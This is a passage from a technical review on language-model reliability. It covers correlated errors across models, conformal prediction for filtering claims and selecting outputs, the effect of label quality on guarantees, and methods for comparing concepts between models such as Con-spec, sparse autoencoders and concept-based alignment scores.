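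Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by estimating from other models how attractive each wrong answer is. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the remaining excess agreement averaged roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The correction matters for deciding whether two models are unusually alike, but it matters less when disagreement is used as a warning, since two models that choose the same wrong option give no warning, whatever the reason they agree.

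More accurate models share more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, a pair's rate of shared wrong answers was 2 percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher when both models' accuracy was one standard deviation above average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

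CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for both being right plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for both choosing the same wrong option, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 90% of the time, CAPA is 0.71. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option instead of their single choices. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, and harder questions seemed to explain only a little of the rise.

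Those models are now dated, but newer ones show similar overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Because there are only two options, when one model is wrong, the chance that another makes the same wrong choice is about 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or 60%.

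The researchers convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For these three it is 1.4. In the tests, mixing providers made little difference to error correlation, which averaged 0.42 among strong models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

A small test suggests that models are sometimes confident in the errors they share. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 71%. Their general preferences among the options would have produced a match only 38% of the time. On shared errors, repeated samples from the same model agreed about 78% of the time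 for the three Claude models together and about 85% of the time for GPT-4.1. Such errors can pass both a check based on repeated samples and a comparison with another model.

In specialised fields the overlap can be higher still. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult patient cases, and in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most of the systems chose the same wrong option. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them, or nearly 6%.

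### Open answers and faulty answer keys

Nearly all these rates come from multiple-choice questions, which have fewer possible wrong answers than open questions, so models' errors are more likely to match. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. They did so on none of 60 competition mathematics problems with numerical answers and on 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics set. On multiple-choice tests, they did so on 3% of the questions in GPQA and 14% of those in MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.

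Even 3% can be serious, because the four models rarely all agreed on GPQA, and 23% of their unanimous answers there were wrong, compared with 0.5% on MATH-500. Some of the shared errors came from a common convention, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. The four models' majority answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, which is low for models of this class, so the exact rates may not hold in a set-up where the models score higher.

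Liu also gives a formula for the rate of unanimous error. With M models of average accuracy a, an error correlation of ρ, and a probability s that a wrong model gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others,

P(all give the same wrong answer) = s^M × product over j from 0 to M − 1 of [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j)

where k = 1/ρ − 1. The product is the chance that all M models are wrong. Four independent models that are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on 0.16% of questions. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, and at that level all four would be wrong on 6.4%, forty times as many. If s is 0.8, they would agree on the same wrong answer on 2.6% of questions.

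Mistakes in the answer key inflate all such figures, especially for good models. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and two judges each err independently on another 4% of cases. When a label is wrong, both judges usually appear to err, so the measured correlation is about 0.46. That is not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for models with an 8% error rate. They tested the effect of faulty labels, but on their group of smaller models, whose many real errors would hide it.

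Grading can have as large an effect. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models from six developers on 41 questions. A provisional regrading cut the average correlation from 0.43 to 0.21. It also cut the share of missed questions that at least four of the six models failed, from 47% to 14%.

Faulty answer keys can't explain all the errors that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models on numerical estimates and found correlations of about 0.65 between their errors after limiting the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' common error by only about 5%. Some overlap is therefore real, but a developer should read the shared errors before trusting a measured rate of overlap. Where people supply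 the labels, a shared "error" may also mean that the models interpreted the task differently from the people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, three models agreed with one another more than with people.

### The effect of shared training data

Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they can all pick up a misconception that is common there. A disagreement score is then low for the misconception, just as it is for a well-known fact, because the models agree on both. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can make their estimate of epistemic uncertainty too low.

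Adding more models that learned the same misconception does not raise the score. The score detects fewer confident errors when the models share more of them. Suppose a second model repeats 60% of the first model's confident errors and never disagrees with a right answer. The formula for two models then gives a d(wrong) of 0.4 and an AUROC of 0.70, however many samples the developer draws from either model.

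As models improve, the two terms of that formula move in opposite directions. The models' right answers overlap more, which reduces false alarms, but their remaining errors also overlap more. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the AUROC of total uncertainty fell on TriviaQA when they compared larger models with the same small ones, although it stayed above the AUROC of within-model variation.

It is still unclear how much of the overlap comes from training data, because the studies of shared errors mostly compare finished models and don't train new ones on different text. Similar fine-tuning, similar internal representations and the wording of the questions could also contribute. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with reinforcement learning, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of fine-tuning is unlikely to explain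 the overlap on its own, at least at that scale.

### Choosing the comparison models

According to Hamidieh and colleagues, the comparison models should cover a range of plausible answers and not be near-copies of one another, and each should count in proportion to its credibility. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the easiest way to meet all three conditions is to use models "trained by different companies". Making near-copies of the model being checked, by adding random noise to its weights, helped less in their tests.

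Choosing models from different companies is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly stated connection. In Liu's tests, error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between families. Most of the reduction came from using a different model, and changing the family added a little more.

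Accuracy matters as much as independence. Hossain and colleagues' small open-weight judges shared few errors with the strong commercial ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small judges were wrong about a third of the time. Their averages allow a rough comparison of what each would contribute as the only check on a strong judge:

| Comparison model | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
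|---|---|---|---|
| Another strong judge | 40% | 4% | 0.68 |
| A small open-weight judge | 55% | 33% | 0.61 |

The small judge catches more errors, but it also flags a third of the right answers. A user who can tolerate many false alarms might still want it. Hamidieh and colleagues' results show the same drawback. Llama was the most accurate of their five models on GSM8K, at 69%, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. When accuracies differ this much, equal weights no longer meet the paper's credibility condition, and a developer should give the weaker models less weight or leave them out.

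Tieman and Markou used responses to 100 open-ended prompts to test whether models whose writing differs in meaning make more independent errors. Pairs with the least similar responses shared about as many errors on other benchmarks as pairs with the most similar ones (0.139 and 0.141 on their corrected scale). A measure based on file compression tracked shared errors better. It compares how well a program compresses two models' responses together and separately, after removing the effect of how often each character occurs. Shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs on this measure to 0.086 for the least similar. The method needs no labels, so it could help to shortlist models, but Tieman and Markou have not tested whether models chosen this way make a better group.

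The most reliable way to test a candidate model is with labelled answers from the task itself. The developer counts how often the candidate disagrees with the main model's wrong answers, d(wrong), and how often it disagrees with the right ones, then computes the AUROC from the two rates. This requires only one answer from each model per question. The main limit is the number of wrong answers available. With 40 of them, a measured d(wrong) of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a near-copy of the main model but not to rank two similar candidates.

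A few models are usually enough. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, comparing a model's answers with those of even one other model worked better than relying on variation among its own answers, and adding a second comparison model typically brought the largest further gain. In their timing test on a single graphics processor, two answers from each of five models took 392 seconds, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model, because the program had to load each model in turn. With one processor per model, the five-model run took about 78 seconds.

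A system can also save work by asking two models first and calling others only when those two disagree. Liu found that this matched the accuracy of calling all four models on MATH-500, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem. On other tasks it lowers accuracy, because the system doesn't call the other models when the first two make the same error.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation because the second model doesn't generate any text. A program runs the first model's answer through the second model and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the words. This requires access to the second model's token probabilities, and it would probably miss a misconception that both models learned.

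## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

An uncertainty score only ranks answers, so a developer who wants to act on it has to decide which scores are too high. A cut-off that works on a few labelled answers may do worse on new ones. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a cut-off with a guaranteed average error rate on new cases, even if the score ranks answers poorly. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, review 106 studies that apply conformal prediction to language models, including some that also take images.

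### The rank argument

For example, a calibration set might contain 99 questions with known answers. Each question gets a score that is high when the model rates the correct answer as unlikely. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. If these questions and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable.

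The new score therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99. Using that 90th smallest score as the threshold gives an error rate of 10%. For n labelled cases and a target error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

P(new score ≤ threshold) = k / (n + 1)

If no two scores are equal, this probability is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 200 labelled cases and a 10% error rate, k is 181 and the probability is 90.05%. Because k cannot be larger than n, a 10% error rate needs at least nine labelled cases and a 1% error rate needs at least 99.

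When the program is in use, the correct option is unknown, so the program keeps every option whose score is at or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model gives "camera" a probability of 0.5, "gun" 0.3 and "phone" 0.2. The scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, so the program returns the set "camera or gun". Over many questions, at least 90% of these sets will contain the correct option. The guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the model is or how its scores are distributed.

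The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions, but a developer usually labels one set and keeps using it. The long-run coverage of the resulting threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about one point with 999.

### Removing claims from a long answer

A model could write a biography in countless ways, and a set of thousands of candidate biographies would be useless to a reader. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead makes a single answer less specific until it is likely to be correct. If the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, "Kentucky" covers a larger set of possible birthplaces than "Hodgenville, Kentucky". The method can always fall back on an empty answer, which cannot be false.

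Their method makes answers less specific by removing claims:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and a scoring method gives each claim a confidence.
2. People mark the claims in n calibration answers as true or false.
3. For each of these answers, a program finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims, even if the cut-off is then raised further.
4. The program takes the k-th smallest of the n cut-offs and removes every claim below it from new answers. A language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

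Suppose a calibration answer has claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. To remove it, the cut-off has to be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.4. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error rate, the program uses the 90th smallest of their cut-offs. At least 90% of new answers will then contain no false claims after filtering, which is a stricter target than making 90% of all claims true.

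Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. They scored confidence in each claim by sampling five more answers and counting how many supported it. Removing roughly half the claims raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 30% to 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from 78% to 93%. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% raised it by around 15 percentage points.

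In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵. It gave the middle term as i instead of −i, so its answer was 3i. The filter removed the error and left a correct but unfinished calculation. In another case, the filter removed everything from an athlete's biography, and the reader got only a suggestion to use a search engine.

Removing claims one at a time works less well for reasoning, because a later step may depend on one the filter has deleted. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension called coherent factuality, which requires the remaining steps to follow from one another. This extension assumes that the developer knows which steps depend on which, but that information may not be available. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the control while the model is still reasoning,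 and reports meeting its coverage targets more efficiently than claim filtering.

### Selecting whole outputs

A hospital may prefer to accept or reject a whole report instead of deleting sentences from it. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects outputs so that, on average, the share of unacceptable ones among those selected is at most a chosen level α, and people can review the rest.

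The developer first labels a set of outputs as acceptable or not, using any criterion. Part of this set trains a small model to predict acceptability from features such as semantic entropy. The other part is for calibration. Each new output then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration outputs predicted to be at least as good as the new one) / (number of calibration outputs + 1)

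An output has a low p-value when few bad outputs looked as good as it did. To choose from m new outputs, the program uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. It sorts the outputs from lowest to highest p-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the first k outputs.

For example, suppose there are 100 new outputs, α is 10%, and 40 of the outputs have a p-value of 0.03 or less. By the rank argument, an average of at most three of the 100 outputs should be unacceptable and have a p-value that low. Three out of 40 is 7.5%, which is within the 10% limit, so the program accepts at least these 40.

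Gui and colleagues tested the method on two language models, with 500 repetitions. On TriviaQA, the share of selected answers that were unacceptable stayed within the target. At a target of 5%, the method selected about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. A simpler rule, which accepted answers whose P(True) was at least 1 − α, exceeded the target error rate because the models were overconfident.

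They also tested a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The error rate again stayed within the target, but the method found a smaller share of the acceptable outputs than it had on the question-answering tasks. About 500 labelled examples, split between training and calibration, were enough for useful results on both kinds of task.

### An average over cases

A 90% guarantee is an average over all the questions a system receives, so a particular answer can have a higher or lower chance of being correct. Suppose 80% of the questions are about well-known subjects and 20% are about obscure ones. If 95% of the filtered answers on well-known subjects are free of false claims but only 70% of those on obscure subjects are, the average is still 90%. A user who asks only about obscure subjects gets a false claim in three answers out of ten.

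*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found this kind of variation in biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. With Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the error rate depended on how many views the person's Wikipedia page had. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) calibrated one threshold for texts about inventions and landmarks together. The threshold met the target on average, but was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks.

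The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but this takes more labels. Cherian and colleagues instead fit a threshold that varies with features of the prompt, and guarantee the target rate for every group the developer specifies in advance. Their filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about rare ones. Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small network to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt's embedding, divide the claim scores by it, and then calibrate as usual. This preserves the average guarantee and brings each category closer to the target, but does not guarantee a rate for each category. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) also replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the prompt.

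No method can extend the guarantee to every possible input without further assumptions. Cherian and colleagues point out that doing so would require prediction sets too large to be informative.

A rule for when to act can also create a subgroup to which the guarantee doesn't apply. Suppose a system produces a set of possible answers to each multiple-choice question, with 90% coverage, and acts only when the set contains a single option. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 sets may miss the correct option. If 500 sets have one option and all the misses are among them, the system is wrong 20% of the time when it acts. Gui and colleagues' method avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the selected outputs.

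### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

The rank argument fails if new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. In the example with well-known and obscure subjects, suppose the share of obscure questions rises from 20% to 50%. With the same threshold, the share of answers without false claims falls from 90% to 82.5%. A developer who knows the new proportions can correct for this by giving the obscure calibration cases more weight when computing the threshold.

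Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of questions, but not for a change in how the model scores the same question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage on multiple-choice questions fell from 90% to 74% when language models first read unanimous wrong answers attributed to other models.

Replacing the model can also break the guarantee. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested claim filtering on language models that receive reference text with each question. When they calibrated the filter on GPT-4's claims and used it on Qwen3-4B's answers, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was large on mathematics problems. A developer who switches models should therefore label some of the new model's outputs and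 recalibrate, even if users' questions stay the same.

When Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share of fully factual answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but it also made the threshold stricter, which left many more answers empty.

### How a weak score meets the target

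Conformal prediction does not guarantee how much useful text will remain. Suppose every answer has ten claims, two of them false, and the confidence scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. A cut-off of t removes both false claims with probability t², so removing both 90% of the time requires a cut-off of about 0.95. The filter then keeps only about 5% of claims, whether true or false. If the scores ranked every true claim above every false one, the filter could keep all eight true claims.

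With these random scores, 59% of the answers are empty. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts towards the 90%. Among the non-empty answers, 24% contain a false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers are not empty, how many of those are factual, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. In their tests, filters with high targets often left too little text to do so.

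Confident errors are especially harmful to a filter. Suppose the score counts how many of five extra samples support a claim, and 10 of 99 calibration answers contain a false claim that all five support. Each of those 10 answers needs a cut-off above five, the maximum score, to remove the false claim. The 90th smallest cut-off is then also above five, so the filter deletes every claim from every answer. The guarantee still holds, but the developer needs a different score or a lower target.

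The same problem can affect language models that grade text. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used conformal prediction to produce sets of possible grades on a five-point scale. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion met the 90% coverage target. But the sets for fluency and consistency excluded almost no grades, with the average set containing between 4.47 and 4.99 of the five.

Better scores make it possible to keep more claims without changing the target. Cherian and colleagues learned a combination of four scores for medical answers, which raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at a 90% target. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model scored claims about as well as language models that used over 100 times as much computation.

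Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary by question. A filter with a fixed 90% target removed nearly all of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Their method kept almost the whole answer but gave the user a lower probability, 63%, that it contained no false claims. Across their medical questions, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were factual.

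### The guarantee applies to the label

In the guarantee, "correct" means whatever the calibration labels mark as correct. If the labellers for the referral-letter chatbot mark every true statement as correct, a filter can keep the unsupported claim about aspirin and still meet its target, even if a doctor would count that claim as an error.

The published experiments all involve such choices. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as factual, so their 80% figure for biographies may include opinions that a reader might reject. Gui and colleagues accepted an answer on TriviaQA if its word-overlap score with a reference was at least 0.3, although wrong answers can also score that high. For the X-ray reports, they used the program CheXbert to extract 14 labels from the model's report and a radiologist's, and accepted the model's report if at least 12 matched. A report could therefore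 miss a collapsed lung and still be accepted. They acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation.

Researchers often use a judge model to label large calibration sets. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write the medical answers and to label the claims in them by comparing them with reference answers, some of which a language model had written. Rubashevskii and colleagues took their labels from GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano and checked its labels against human ones. In each case, the guarantee is that the filtered text will satisfy the labelling process at the target rate. The text may satisfy users at a different rate, depending on how closely the labels match their judgement.

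Random labelling mistakes often do not reduce coverage. If a labeller picks a wrong option at random, the model has usually given that option a low probability, so its score is high. This raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy labels usually raise coverage of the true labels above the target, with a few exceptions.

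Systematic differences are more dangerous because they can push the threshold the other way. Suppose a model confidently repeats a misconception and the judge model marks it as true. The program then doesn't raise the threshold, and the filter lets the same misconception through in new answers. This is plausible because different language models often make the same errors. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that labelling errors can make the real coverage either higher or lower than the target. According to *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), a guarantee for noisy labels extends to the true labels only under extra conditions on how the two sets of scores compare.

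A developer can instead make agreement with people the target. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the judge-model verdicts likely to match human preferences. The method was set up so that agreement should reach the target in at least 90% of runs. With one sequence of three judge models, it did so in 94.8% of runs on the AlpacaEval dataset but only 51.6% on HH-RLHF, another set of human preferences. If the true agreement rate were exactly at the target, chance would put about half the runs below it. Agreement on HH-RLHF may therefore have been close to the target, but the method fell well short of the intended 90% of runs.

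Even a valid guarantee applies only to agreement with the people who supplied the labels. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating such guarantees as proof of correctness, and *CS-WCP* (2026) adds that coverage does not show that a judge model is unbiased or fit to make decisions on its own.

The same problem arises with a label such as "threat". Suppose a security company calibrates a system on images in which labellers marked anyone in military gear as a threat. The system may detect 90% of the labelled threats while also raising alarms about soldiers holding cameras. The company could measure this mismatch by asking the guards who will use the system to relabel a random sample of the cases it flags. If they reject 15 out of 100, the rate of disagreement across all flagged cases is probably between 8% and 22%. Recalibrating on more of the original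 labels would not reduce this rate.

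## Checking whether two models represent the same concepts

Two image classifiers may both label a photograph "truck", one because of the wheels and the other because of the road, where most trucks in its training pictures appeared. Comparing their labels would not reveal this difference unless the test photographs included one such as a truck in a field. Researchers who want to know whether two models use the same concept therefore also compare the models' embeddings.

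Two models' embeddings are hard to compare because the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. The seventh number in one model's vectors does not correspond to the seventh in another's, and rotating all of a model's embeddings changes the numbers without losing any information. A program can either translate one model's embeddings into the other's space or compare which inputs each model places close together. Mangal and colleagues' method for image classifiers takes the first approach.

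### Writing down what a classifier should represent

Mangal and colleagues write their expectations in a small logical language called Con-spec. It has two basic statements: that the classifier gives an image a certain label, and that one concept is stronger in the image than another. Users combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For example,

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

means that if the classifier predicts "truck", wheels should be more strongly represented than ears. An expectation can also go from concepts to labels: an image with wheels and metal but no ears should be labelled a truck or a car. Because the basic statements compare two concepts, nobody has to decide how strong "wheels" must be to count as present.

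A classifier has no text input, so the method measures concept strength in CLIP's shared space for images and text. To find a direction for "wheels", the method puts the word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of a …", and averages CLIP's embeddings of the captions. CLIP's measure of the concept's strength in an image is the cosine between this direction and the image's embedding.

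To get the strength according to the classifier, the program first has to translate the classifier's embedding f(x) of an image x into CLIP's space. It uses an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix M and adds a vector d. Gradient descent chooses M and d to minimise

average over training images of ‖M f(x) + d − g(x)‖²

where g(x) is CLIP's embedding of the same image. Then

strength(concept, x) = cos(M f(x) + d, concept direction)

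If the translated embedding of an image has a cosine of 0.24 with "wheels" and 0.18 with "ears", the statement "wheels > ears" holds.

An affine map can rotate, stretch and shift a space but cannot bend it. This limit is useful because a flexible enough map could make almost any two sets of embeddings match. But an affine map from 512-dimensional embeddings can still usually fit 513 images perfectly, even when the two models have nothing in common. The map's quality therefore has to be measured on images that were not used to fit it.

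### The case study

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, which people had marked for 18 attributes such as "wings" and "metallic". The classifier, a small network called ResNet18, labelled 96.7% of the test images correctly, and CLIP labelled 98.8%.

The researchers treated an attribute as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of that class's training images. Trucks had six relevant attributes: wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these with each of the 12 other attributes gave 72 expectations for trucks, and the ten classes together gave 522.

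On the test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings (R² = 0.786). The researchers then measured how often each expectation held on images of its class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for expectations involving "text". Those also did poorly with CLIP's own image embeddings, so the problem probably comes from CLIP or the captions rather than ResNet18.

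The two spaces still disagreed on some images. ResNet18 labelled a photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP labelled it correctly. When the researchers translated ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space and classified it there, the label was still "ship". A ship that ResNet18 had labelled as a frog was also classified as a frog after translation. The map preserved these mistakes, which suggests that the method measures something about the classifier and doesn't just reproduce CLIP's own representation of the image.

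High rates don't establish that two models share a concept. Suppose a classifier's embedding recorded only which of the ten classes an image belonged to. The best affine map would send every truck to the average CLIP embedding of a truck, which is presumably closer to "wheels" than to "ears". The expectation would then hold for every truck, even though the classifier didn't represent wheels separately from trucks. A harder test would be to cover the wheels and measure whether the strength of "wheels" falls. Researchers could do this with RIVAL10, which marks where each attribute appears in the picture.

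### What "verified" means here

An expectation that holds on every test image could still fail on another image. Mangal and colleagues therefore also used a solver to search a whole region of the classifier's embedding space for violations. For the expectation about wheels and ears, the solver looks for an embedding w that meets four conditions:

- each of its 512 numbers lies between a lower and an upper limit
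- the classifier's score for "truck" is at least as high as for any other class
- z = M w + d
- z · ears > z · wheels + ε

Here "ears" and "wheels" stand for the concept directions, scaled to length 1. A cosine would also divide by the length of z, but that length appears on both sides and cancels. ResNet18 computes its class scores from w with a single linear layer, so all the conditions are linear and the solver takes only seconds. The solver maximizes ε, which measures how badly the expectation can fail. If it finds no violation, the expectation holds everywhere in the region.

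The result depends heavily on the region checked. The researchers started with a box around the embeddings of all the images that ResNet18 labelled "truck", bounded by the lowest and highest values in each dimension. Violations were smaller in a box around only the correctly labelled trucks, and smaller again in 11 still smaller boxes for different kinds of truck image. But the boxes in which every expectation held contained just one embedding each, so the proof showed no more than testing that one image would. When they checked CLIP itself as a classifier, they found counterexamples to every expectation they tried.

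Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any possible photograph. If two of the numbers in an embedding always rise together, real images might lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but a box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). In an embedding of 512 numbers, most of the box can contain no real images. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say nobody yet knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs mathematically.

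A verified result also holds only for CLIP's concepts, which may not match people's. The researchers address this by verifying only concepts that CLIP represents well, but someone has to establish separately which concepts those are. Measuring the rates on real images requires no proof, and researchers also plot these rates as heatmaps to look for errors.

### Matching features between language models

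Con-spec requires a list of concepts in advance. For language models, researchers often have a program find the concepts, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector h from a few entries in a large dictionary. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives the standard form:

a = σ(W h + b)

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Each d is a feature, a direction in the model's activation space, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. The dictionary typically has tens of thousands of features, with at most a few hundred active at once. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable condition, and they check by reading the passages that activate it most.

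To compare two language models, a program can run both on the same text and pair the features, found by sparse autoencoders, that are active in the same places. For example, a feature that responds to nationalities in one model might match feature 9,000 in the other. Matched features are candidates for shared concepts, but an unmatched feature may be an accident of training the autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can work well without its features being reproducible, and cites earlier work that found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A sensible baseline is to train two autoencoders on one model and count how many of their features match.

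Using one dictionary for all the models avoids the matching step. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this, as does *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which uses a small adapter for each language model to convert its activations into a shared space and trains a single autoencoder on the results. The dictionary has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. When two models read the same input, about 24 of the 32 active features were the same, or about 60% of the features active in either model. Two random sets of 32 would share 0.03 features on average. Pairs that included OLMo, a model that the autoencoder had not been trained on, did equally well. One shared feature responds to cardinal numbers and another to words for nationalities.

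The adapters exist to make the models comparable, so they may cause some of the overlap. High overlap shows that the models' activations can be translated into common features, but not that the models organise the information in the same way.

### The concept-based alignment score

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a way to compare language models without translation and without assuming that a concept is a single direction. A program collects the activations for up to 100,000 tokens at one layer, compresses each to 50 numbers, and finds dense clusters, which the researchers treat as concepts. Each token gets a degree of membership P between 0 and 1 in every cluster, and many tokens belong to none.

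The program then asks whether two models group the same tokens together. Within one model, the similarity of tokens i and j is

s(i, j) = 1 − ½ × sum over clusters c of |P(i, c) − P(j, c)|

and the concept-based alignment (CBA) score of models A and B is

CBA = 1 − average over pairs of tokens of |s_A(i, j) − s_B(i, j)|

Suppose model A groups "Paris" with "London" and "ran" with "jumped", while model B puts "Paris", "London" and "ran" in one cluster and "jumped" in another. The models treat three of the six word pairs differently, so the score is 0.5. How either model numbers its clusters doesn't affect the score.

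Specht and colleagues found strong alignment between Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Layers at similar relative depths matched best, even though the models differ in their number of layers. Alignment scores between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were much lower and showed only a weak version of the same pattern. These two models divide text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched tokens that cover the same characters.

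The score also measures how much further training changes a model's concepts. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with three successive versions of Tulu 3, a model fine-tuned from it. Training the base model on example responses changed its concepts most. Later training on preferences and on checkable answers changed them less, and all the scores stayed above 0.8.

A CBA score needs a baseline, because unrelated models score above 0. In these experiments, about 45% of tokens belonged to a cluster on average. If each of two models put 45% of tokens firmly into one of many small clusters, and the two groupings were unrelated, the expected score would be about 0.63. It is this high because a pair of unclustered tokens counts as fully similar and a clustered token paired with an unclustered one counts as half similar, so many pairs look alike in both models by chance. The Tulu scores are well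 above this baseline, but a score of 0.65 between two model families would be very little evidence that they share concepts.

Matching individual clusters is less reliable than comparing whole groupings. When Specht and colleagues paired clusters from two Tulu versions, they allowed clusters without a good partner to stay unmatched. Most pairs at layer 14 made sense, but at layer 15 even a highly ranked pair matched the beginnings of names with equality symbols, so someone has to read the matched clusters before treating them as the same concept.

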